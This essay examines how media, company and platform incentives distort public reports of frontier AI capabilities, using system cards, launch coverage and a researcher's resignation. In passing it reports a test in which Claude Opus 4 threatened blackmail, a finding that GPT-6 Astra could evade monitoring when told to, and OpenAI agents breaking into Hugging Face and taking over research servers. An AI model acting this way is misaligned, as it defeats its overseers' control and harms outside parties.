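# How media and platform incentives distort public reporting of frontier AI capabilities

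## How claims about new AI models reach the public

Most people learn what the newest AI systems can do from news stories and social media posts. These draw on company announcements, long safety reports and write-ups of single tests, which few readers open. Several people handle a claim between the test and the reader, and they differ a good deal in how much time they have and what they stand to gain.

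Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In September 2026 they included GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Claude Fable 5.1 from its rival Anthropic. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition. The wording adopted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul covers models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, so the boundary moves with every major release. Other definitions also require that a model be capable of severely harming public safety. California law instead sets a fixed threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training. The moving boundary matters most for news reporting, because a true statement about last year's best model may be false of this year's.

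### The system card

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results, risks and known limits. The developer writes the card, decides what goes in it and runs most of the tests, though outside testers supply some results. The idea goes back to a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, who proposed a one- or two-page record for every released model, like a food label. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) recounts this history and distinguishes the card from a company's standing risk policy. The policy sets the danger thresholds, and the card reports how one model measures up to them.

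System cards now contain four main kinds of material. Benchmark scores come from fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. Test scenarios are artificial situations built to see how a model behaves, such as the fictional company in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer. Incidents are things that went wrong during training or internal use. Risk ratings place the model on the company's own scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones.

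The one-page label has grown into a document that can now exceed 100 pages. The programmer Simon Willison, in *System Card*, put the Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025 at 120 pages, nearly three times as long as its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is 245 pages long. Benchmark scores fill only about 15 of those pages. About 90 assess whether the model behaves as its makers intend. The rest contains material on weapons risks, hacking, the model's possible welfare and staff impressions, along with appendices and a list of web addresses that Anthropic blocked during one exam. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and counted roughly 476,000 words. They also found that laboratories often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different tools and settings, so two long cards may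 have few results that a reader can compare.

Some claims about new AI models reach the public because the law requires developers to publish them. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when they release a model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part. The statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and permits redactions for trade secrets and security. However, a California Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

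Much of a card consists of qualifiers, which are conditions or limits stated in the source that change what a finding means, such as "an earlier version" or "when told to". OpenAI built one set of Astra's safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Without that warning, a reader would mistake the failure rate on the hardest cases for the rate in daily use. Anthropic tests several "snapshots" of a model during training. Its results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise stated, but some of the most quotable behaviour comes from earlier ones.

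### From the test to the reader

**Internal tests.** Company researchers and some outside testers have more time to examine a new model than anyone else in the chain. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before it published the model's system card. The testers' job is to find failures before customers do, so they count finding a striking failure as a success.

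Companies write a new model's card to meet the release date, and the deadline leads to errors. They need the card to meet their legal duties and stand up to expert readers, but they also want to sell the model. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card a day after publication, and the changes included removing a quotation that came from a different model. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and added limitations to its alignment section on September 9. On September 22, it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had set up the earlier test wrongly. Stories published on launch day could not include any of these changes.

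**Company posts.** Executives and communications staff choose when to post. OpenAI wrote about Astra's hacking abilities before release and promised the test details in the card at launch, so the claim circulated for some days without the evidence. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* condensed the card into a short numbered list. Anthropic keeps similar digests on its Transparency Hub (2026). Individual employees post within minutes, without such editing, and gain attention for themselves and their employer. Anthropic, Google and Meta also launched models in the week of Astra's release, and a Meta post read "gemini who?". Campsie and colleagues observed that even posts from junior researchers can now set off widespread alarm.

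Companies often brief selected journalists before a launch, sometimes under an embargo, which is an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. This gives journalists a little time to read the material, but it also makes the company the story's first source. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes three OpenAI executives and nobody from outside the company. Its "reality check", a sentence noting that the model's real-world performance remains to be seen, appears well down the page, and the story ends with a notice that it "is developing".

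The news business rewards speed. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, said that "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace" and that even a day's delay can hurt a story. Porto thinks the later report on whether the product worked goes missing because reporters have by then moved to the next launch.

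An editor, often not the reporter, writes the headline in minutes to get people to open the story. Other outlets then publish their own versions, often within hours and without a reporter at the briefing, to attract some of the readers searching for the news that day. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) carried the "AGI era" line in its headline on the afternoon of the launch. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, described to Straight Arrow a "swarming effect" among journalists, who feel that the whole world is discussing a subject because people on their own timelines are.

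Chatbots also rewrite the news, and their makers compete to offer useful, readable answers. The best evidence on how chatbots handle qualifiers is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three changes: a counted result turned into a statement about a whole category, a past-tense finding turned into a present-tense fact, and a description turned into advice. On medical articles, the odds of such broad conclusions were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries by human experts. Asking the models for accuracy made the problem worse overall. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalized. The newest models in the study date from early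 2025, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Newer systems do well on plain facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots answered 88.1% of questions about emerging news correctly on average, and that the best erred about once in 22 questions. The paper treats this accuracy as a concern because a system that fails 5% of the time invites more trust than one that fails 30% of the time. But the study did not set out to measure how faithfully chatbots describe a test's conditions, which is harder than correctly stating who released what.

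Anyone can post on social media immediately and for free, and the reward is replies and shares. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared some 800 findings from academic papers with reports of the same findings in science news or tweets. Tweets stated the finding more generally than the paper in 67% of cases, compared with 43% for news, and were markedly more sensational in 51%, compared with 40% for news. The two hardly differed on overstated certainty, at about a third each. The people who labelled the pairs often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain, and the sample doesn't include system cards, but the gap in generality is still large enough to take seriously.

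Commentary by newsletter writers and other specialists comes last. They can spend days on a model, and their subscribers pay for depth. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose reviews of new models can reach book length, wrote in *GPT 5.5* that the system card "is where we start", and complained that OpenAI's cards gave little information compared with Anthropic's "giant doorstops". Such commentary restores many of the qualifiers that earlier stages dropped, but its readers are mostly people who already follow the field closely.

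### What counts as distortion

Coverage can misrepresent a model in three ways. Promotion makes the model seem more capable or useful than the evidence shows, alarm makes it seem more dangerous or independent, and dismissal makes it seem less capable or less risky. One story can do more than one of these. A headline's tone, whether frightening or calm, is a poor guide to its accuracy.

One way to test a story's claim is to compare it with the passage it came from, including all the qualifiers, and ask whether a reader of the story would believe something that a reader of the passage would not. Wührl and colleagues compared reports with papers on four points: whether the report changes a correlation into a cause, how certain it sounds, how widely it applies the finding, and how strongly it appeals to emotion. For AI models, the comparison would also cover which version the company tested,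 what instructions the model had, and who ran the test. It has to check for understatement as well as overstatement. In the same data, 15% of the findings that papers stated with certainty became uncertain in the reports, and 13% went from uncertain to certain.

At the Astra briefing, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He said of the model's claim to the title, "I think it might be about this model." The International Business Times headline had OpenAI saying that Astra "marks the beginning" of the AGI era. The headline turned Brockman's tentative personal view into a company assertion, though the distortion is mild because he is OpenAI's president and supplied the slogan.

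By contrast, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* tends to understate the risk. The article reports the "critical" rating, but someone who read only the headline would think the danger was under control, even though OpenAI itself had written that models of this class could evade its monitoring under adversarial conditions. This is dismissal by the definition above, and it favors OpenAI.

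That monitoring result could also easily be made to sound alarming. OpenAI obtained it largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so a story saying that Astra hides from its overseers would fail the test if it left out the instruction. Axios included the condition, reporting that the difficulty arose "in evaluations designed to test whether it could evade oversight".

A report can be faithful to its source and still be wrong if the source is wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed faithfulness to the original text, not whether the original conclusions were sound. A reporter who accurately copied Astra's first HealthBench scores from the card on September 3 would still have misinformed readers about the model. Sources can also mislead through how they present their findings. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found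 that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety inconspicuously, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's researchers found similar problems in OpenAI's documents.

A different problem with academic papers is that they often test old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, found that GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026, and that in 185 of 3,868 papers from that year, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. Even a careful news story about such a paper can mislead readers about what AI can do now. If the reporter makes an error, it is presenting an old model's result as news about frontier AI.

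People who study the coverage disagree about which way it errs. Some think it exaggerates what AI can do because newsrooms repeat the claims of companies that profit from them. Others think it understates AI because reporting lags behind the models or dismisses real evidence of capability and danger as marketing. Still others think it mostly follows ordinary news habits, such as the preference for novelty that Porto describes, and would look much the same on any beat with this many product launches. These views can overlap. Straight Arrow reports that Felix Simon, who has studied AI coverage at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks both that journalists accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny and that they underestimate the effects the technology already has.

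## The view that coverage exaggerates what AI can do

Critics who think the press exaggerates what AI can do disagree about who benefits. Some blame the companies, arguing that even warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful their products are. Others blame safety advocates, who make frightening claims, and the outlets that gain readers by printing them. Coverage of one resignation in September 2026 offers evidence for both accounts.

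### The Coxon resignation

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In his post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best people at nearly everything. In *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, the newsletter writer Jack Hopkins (2026) reported that the post had 104 million views by the next day and that The Wall Street Journal had run the story within hours.

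Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that estimate spread most widely. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, mockingly called it "the prophecy", and others in the industry soon gave estimates of 20% or 30%.

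Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate about the coming decade and could not have been calculated from past cases. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he judged current models to be low-risk. A reader who saw the percentage without these qualifiers could easily have mistaken it for a measurement of the danger from products already on sale.

Critics mainly fault reporters for not asking where the numbers came from. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) wrote that journalists repeated the round figures, seldom asked for evidence and rarely pressed Coxon on how extinction would happen. The technology writer Karl Bode complained in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) that The New York Times had presented the resignation as a whistleblower's "rebellion" and that nobody had asked Coxon whom he voted for. Bode thought the question relevant because Coxon had gone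 on Fox News and praised President Trump's deal-making.

Jones's complaint is stronger. Coxon's vote has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but someone who had worked on pretraining at two leading laboratories could presumably have described things that outsiders had not seen. Still, "seldom" is an impression, because neither writer counted interviews.

Bode also altered the claim he was attacking. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he wrote that Coxon believes software could soon "gain full human-level awareness" and destroy humanity. Coxon's post opens with a warning about superintelligence, which concerns what a system can do, and software could be dangerous without being aware of anything. Bode's version is stranger and easier to dismiss than the prediction Coxon opened with.

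### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. It means criticism of a technology that accepts, and so spreads, its makers' claims about its power. Vinsel was thinking mostly of academics and journalists who believed a company's boasts but called the technology terrible instead of wonderful. Its meaning has since changed. Jones defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which places the fault with a calculating company rather than a credulous critic. Under Vinsel's definition, no one has to act in bad faith, and a reporter can produce criti-hype while sincerely trying to hold a company to account.

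The best-known critics of AI hype are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) separates "boosters", who promise that AI will transform life for the better, from "doomers", who fear that AI will end it. According to a review in Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna argue that doomers add to the hype because they too exaggerate the industry's importance, while ignoring the harm it already does. They also say the exaggeration is easy to believe because people are used to finding a mind behind fluent language, so they imagine one behind a chatbot's answers.

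The term "artificial intelligence" also makes exaggeration easier. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term as if it referred to one coherent set of technologies, when it doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, gives the example of A.J. Jacobs, who wrote in The New York Times about trying to live without AI for 48 hours. Jacobs had to give up email because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. A reader of that article would conclude that AI is already everywhere and indispensable, and might credit chatbot companies with what spam filters do. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie advise writers to describe what people build and use a system to do, and to attribute actions to those people.

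Other writers focus on how companies benefit from fear of AI. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. According to Bode, doom talk lets companies overstate what their software can do, builds support for laws that protect them from competitors, distances executives from their own bad decisions, and distracts the public from the weakness of American regulators. Many of these critics agree with the point about laws. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), Stoller writes that AI's builders may end up deciding how governments regulate them, which he considers a more immediate danger than the machines themselves.

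Jeff Jarvis, a veteran critic of the news business, puts more of the blame on journalists. He writes that "news media lap up the AI overlords' claims of suprahuman power" and treat company heads as intellectuals. He thinks reporters should cover those executives' beliefs, a cluster of futurist philosophies in which creating superhuman minds is humanity's great task. Stephen Downes, who quoted Jarvis's essay in his commentary *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* (2026), called it overstated and even crude, "but it's not wrong". Maréchal (2026) makes a calmer version of the same point in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. She writes that mainstream discussion treats it as settled that AI is the most transformative technology of all time, and leaves out the odder beliefs behind that conclusion.

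Most of this criticism concerns motives, but Timnit Gebru, who helped propose the model card in 2019, and Bender tried to check the claims. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (2026), a column for MIT Technology Review, they reported what specialists thought of the summer's big AI stories. In one of these, from July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gebru and Bender wrote that security experts saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

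Gebru and Bender also discussed OpenAI's mathematical results in their column. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), mathematicians who at first admired Astra's results later found them less original than they had seemed, and some accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Gebru and Bender think that phrases such as "rogue model" help a company by making its product seem superhuman and by shifting blame from the company to the product.

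### Fear as the product

In the Freethink essay *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt collects signs that frightening stories attract readers. In 2023, The New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a columnist's marriage, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the paper's history. A Guardian writer said that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. A Financial Times essay on "God-like AI" was the site's most-read story on the day it appeared.

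These examples are suggestive, but they are all popular stories, and the list omits frightening ones that few people read. Only the Guardian figure compares alarming coverage with any other kind, and it rests on two articles. The journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed also gave other reasons for the gloomy coverage. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, pointed out that congratulating a company holds nobody to account, so a reporter who never looked at traffic figures might still prefer bad news.

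Weiss-Blatt traces fear of AI to two overlapping movements. The rationality movement grew up around the online forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruism tries to direct charity to wherever it will do the most good. Leading figures in both regard AI as a possible cause of human extinction, and Weiss-Blatt credits three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to that risk. She wants reporters who cover such warnings to ask who is giving them, what ideas shaped them, and who pays for the work. For instance, she thinks a story about the Future of Life Institute lobbying for strict rules should mention the half-billion dollars in cryptocurrency that the institute received in 2021.

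Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, also called the fear of AI a moral panic in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction from the history of Prohibition between "Baptists", who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and "bootleggers", who profited from the ban. His bootleggers include AI executives who would gain from rules that keep out new competitors. On this point he agrees with Stoller, a critic of corporate monopoly with whom he otherwise has little in common. Andreessen himself gains if AI products succeed, so Weiss-Blatt's question about money applies to him as much as to the people he criticises.

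Weiss-Blatt's own evidence makes it hard to maintain her claim that the people who build AI and the people who want to stop them "are not the same". She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Anthropic's funding announcements from 2021 and 2022 list all three of the donors she names as investors. Anthropic also paid for Coxon's and Hubinger's work.

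The two accounts therefore overlap more than they seem to. Jarvis and Weiss-Blatt want reporters to investigate the same movements. Weiss-Blatt and Bender both object to writing that gives software wants and feelings. In the notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna attack "AI safety" grifters along with the rest of the industry. But Weiss-Blatt thinks advocates are obstructing a useful industry, whereas Bender and Hanna think the advocates and the companies are promoting the same story.

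### From motive to headline

Critics argue that AI companies gain from seeming powerful and that reporters depend on these companies, so the companies' claims reach the public unchecked.

Good evidence supports the first step when the claims are optimistic. Elon Musk's SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Maréchal notes that much of its pitch to investors rested on the industry being close to AI that surpasses human intellect. SpaceX is now worth more than $2 trillion. When the claims are frightening, the step also requires fear to attract more money than it drives away. Jacobin observes that talk of extinction hasn't hurt business. That may be because fear attracts investors, or because they ignore it and look at revenue.

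Reporters depend on companies for interviews and early access. That dependence can produce stories like the Axios report on Astra's launch, which featured three OpenAI executives and no outsider. Money also affects coverage. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, has written that shallow or sensational technology stories need fewer resources than careful ones and often attract more readers.

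Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the industry, gives an example of the last step in *Sincerity Wins The War*, published in Where's Your Ed At. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Zitron complained that Business Insider, Fortune, Mashable and others repeated the figure as though it were a fact, a kind of story he calls "guy said thing". Yet the same essay praises a mainstream reporter who called Amodei a salesman and pointed out that little of what he had said was new. MIT Technology Review, which published Gebru and Bender's column, had already run a package of sceptical articles, *Hype Correction*, which became a finalist for a journalism award. Dependence on companies therefore doesn't silence everyone, but finding out how often claims go unchallenged would require systematic counts of coverage.

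Reporters' dependence on the industry doesn't explain the Coxon story well. They needed no favours from Anthropic to cover a public post attacking the company, and Anthropic had not pitched the story to them. Tens of millions of people had seen the post. Weiss-Blatt's explanation, that outlets print frightening stories because people read them, fits better. The argument about dependence works better for product launches.

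### What a motive cannot show

If Anthropic or a safety charity gains from a claim, a reporter has a reason to check it, but the gain doesn't show that the claim is false, just as a drug may work even though its maker profits from a successful trial. Gebru and Bender's appeal to specialists is therefore a stronger argument than commentary on share prices.

Their examples are mixed. Poor security explains why nobody stopped OpenAI's agents, but not how the agents got into another company's systems. The standfirst of MIT Technology Review's September 2026 report on the industry's calls for a slowdown described a badly trained model rather than one that was too clever. That is a fair correction to talk of superintelligence, though a badly trained model that breaks into other companies' systems is still dangerous. Since the column appeared, AI systems have proved several famous open conjectures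 in mathematics, and computers have checked the proofs, so doubts about the summer's results are no longer a good guide to what the technology can do.

The critics disagree about how well AI works. Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". Karpf accepts that today's AI "isn't vaporware", the industry's word for products that never arrive, and applies the word only to the future that companies promise. His position is easier to defend because he doesn't have to explain away each new result.

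Some warnings also come from people with little to gain. Coxon, for example, gave up his job at Anthropic. Bode replies that Coxon had worked there for only four months and had already made a small fortune, which is a reason to doubt how much he sacrificed. But someone trying to promote Anthropic would be unlikely to resign, so the resignation is decent evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though not that he was right.

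The critics' argument is harder to apply to Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to press reports, OpenAI had trained Astra with a technique that made it more capable but harder to understand. Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, as Lovely reported in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* (2026). Lovely also complained that OpenAI would not explain what happened when its agents took over a cluster of its own research servers. If frightening stories were simply good advertising, OpenAI would have had good reason to tell that one in full. Weiss-Blatt would still want to know who pays for Greenblatt's work, which is a reasonable question, but it doesn't make his warning an advertisement for OpenAI.

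The theory that fear is advertising can also be made to fit anything a company does. On this view, a company that boasts is selling, one that warns is selling more subtly, and a chief executive who asks for a slowdown, as Amodei did that September with support from several rivals, is protecting his company's lead. Each of these explanations may be true in a particular case, but a reporter cannot use the theory to tell an honest warning from a dishonest one, because it explains both the same way.

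### The critics' reply

Jones argues that the burden of proof is on people who predict the end of humanity, and that reporters should ask for their evidence before printing the number. This holds whether or not the prediction is true, and it is the critics' strongest point about the Coxon coverage. Jones overreaches when he adds that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Hubinger's fear depends on this process. AI systems already write most of the leading laboratories' code, which is some evidence of it, but falls far short of showing that it will continue without people.

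In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan gives a more radical answer, arguing that hype is a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because of its effects (Green, 2026). Hype, on this view, concentrates money and power in the industry, speeds the spread of AI and leaves the public with little say over where the technology goes. The objection that a motive doesn't make a claim false is therefore beside the point, since true claims can also entrench a company. Green recommends organised resistance and has little faith in better public understanding of AI. Green may be right about power, but deliberately sets aside the scientific validity of the claims, so the argument doesn't help an editor decide whether a headline is accurate.

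The critics also hold that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Jones lists copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, and Bode adds insurers' use of automated systems to refuse people health care. Other writers equally suspicious of the industry disagree. Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, that the same run of alarming reports was reason to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". Houser, who thinks the industry has fed such alarms for its own benefit, concedes that this alarm got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation and prompted new action from states and cities.

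Most of these critics think some of the danger is real. Bode accepts that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast and that criminals could use AI to develop biological weapons. Jones also regards AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure as serious risks. His title refers to the boy who cried wolf, a fable in which a real wolf eventually comes, and he worries that after so many round numbers, the public will no longer be able to tell which warnings to believe.

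## The view that coverage understates what AI can do

Other writers think the larger error is understating what AI can do. They argue that people who keep hearing that AI is a con or a bubble miss what it can already do and fail to prepare for what comes next. The technology journalist Casey Newton made an early version of this case in December 2024 in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, which divides critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton, who belongs to the second group, accused the first of focusing on AI's weakest results while engineers improved its best ones.

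Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, who had published prompts that two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, answered incorrectly. By 2023, GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told Newton that newer models often learn the exact examples critics publish and still fail on slight variations. That is a fair objection to the test, but readers who remember only the early failures will still underrate current models.

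### The VET framework

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris gives the most systematic version of the argument in *VET*, a paper published in June 2026. The title stands for valence, effectiveness and trajectory, the three scales on which Morris places opinions about AI.

Valence is how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is. It covers expected effects, such as lost jobs or faster medical research, and attitudes to wider matters such as capitalism and privacy. Effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks AI works, including how often it makes mistakes and how it compares with people. Trajectory covers the speed of technical progress, adoption and effects on society, which can differ greatly. AI might find promising drugs in weeks, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials.

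Morris uses the scales to pick out four common stories about AI in the American media:

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

She puts essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic under hype, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, under doom. She puts Bender, Hanna and Marcus under denial. Her main example of normalcy is the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology".

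Morris criticises all four narratives, but her objections to denial and normalcy amount to an argument that many people underrate AI. She doesn't show how common this error is. She doesn't count articles, and her main examples of denial are a book and a newsletter rather than news reports. She also suspects that normalcy gets less media attention than the other narratives because it is less extreme.

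VET gives Morris's affiliation as the University of Washington and names no industry employer. However, the biography in Morris (2026), a notice for a lecture that January, lists her as Director for Human-AI Interaction Research at Google DeepMind and an affiliate professor at the university. *AI Centrism*, Paris IAS's page about her writing residency in May, mentions leadership roles at Google and Microsoft without dating them. VET does state that the opinions are her own, not any institution's. But Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models, and a paper that teaches readers to vet claims about AI should have disclosed that connection. The omission is a reason to check her evidence, most of which anyone can look up.

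### What denial leaves out

Morris points to how people use AI as evidence against those who deny its capabilities. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software companies encourage or require their programmers to use AI tools, and one recent model scored 87.6% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. AI note-taking gives doctors more time with patients, and AI has found serious security flaws that human experts had missed. Morris also thinks critics too often compare AI with perfection. A diagnostic system that makes mistakes could still help patients if it makes fewer than their doctors do.

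Some of this evidence is weak. Popularity shows that people want a product, not that its answers are right, and an employer can require a tool that doesn't help. The list also mixes different technologies. Marcus had made the same complaint about Newton's examples, some of which he suspected came from special-purpose systems rather than the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Bender calls this mixing part of the marketing pitch. The objection may well apply to Morris's medical imaging examples, but it is weaker against her examples from programming and computer security, where general-purpose models did much of the work.

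The best evidence now comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the community around Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the result. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. The figure suits Yudkowsky's argument, since he has long warned that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but if it is accurate, the forecasters were off by nine years.

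Morris also sees a contradiction in denial, which says that AI doesn't work yet warns that people will adopt it too quickly. There is little contradiction, because a company may replace good staff with a worse system that is cheaper. Marcus made a similar point against Newton's two camps: a model with no grasp of facts is still useful for producing propaganda.

### Marcus's own position

Marcus disputes the group Newton placed him in. In his reply, *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that AI is obviously real and that he uses some form of it almost every day. He thinks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are "wildly overrated" but already dangerous. He expects AGI to arrive, though not soon, and thinks it will need new ideas and systems that combine language models with other components. He would bet heavily that just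 making the models bigger will bring diminishing returns, but he would not bet "the entire species" on it, so he wants strong regulation and a global treaty.

Someone who calls for a treaty on AI is not telling people to ignore it. Morris concedes that his version of denial is narrower than Bender and Hanna's, because he objects to the current technical approach rather than to the idea of machine intelligence. Willison (2024) links to a reply to Newton by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics, including one that studies what the models can do and enjoys finding their flaws.

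Marcus's headlines are blunter than his arguments. Morris cites one from 2026, "Turns out Generative AI was a scam". Someone who read only that headline would not guess that Marcus wants the world to prepare for AGI. Newton complained that Marcus's work lends academic credibility to people with cruder views. Marcus reasonably thought it unfair to blame him for what others made of his arguments, but he is responsible for the headlines in his own newsletter.

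In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but corrected people on social media who thought that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. The 250,000-page proof relied on the proof assistant Lean and on mathlib, a Lean library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Marcus doubts that the method will transfer to other fields, such as medicine and business, because they have no equivalent. He compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much outside chess.

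The correction restored an important qualifier, but the comparison is poor because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. Marcus notes that he predicted in 2024 that methods based on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. But in his reply to Newton that year, he listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had "remotely robustly solved". A reader who relied on that reply would not have expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within two years.

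### What writers gain from dismissal

Critics of AI hype often ask who profits from it, and the same question applies to dismissing AI. Part of the audience dislikes AI and rewards writers who share the feeling. The newsletter writer Max Read describes a strong anti-AI mood on social media, where people who admitted to using AI, especially in creative work, faced intense criticism. When Newton disagreed in an essay, the replies on the social network Bluesky were "absolutely scathing", according to Marcus.

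Moderate critics can face similar pressure. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call acknowledging AI's harms while allowing for responsible use an "untenable middle ground". They say they are criticizing the systems and the companies behind them, not the character of users. Even so, a writer who wants to stay on good terms with readers who share this view has a reason not to report that a tool worked well.

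Reporters also risk their reputations more by repeating a false company claim than by dismissing a true one. A failed product exposes the first mistake immediately, but the second usually goes unnoticed because the proof may come months later, when few people remember the original story. Dismissing a claim as marketing is quick and requires no technical knowledge, and it sounds plausible because companies always have something to sell.

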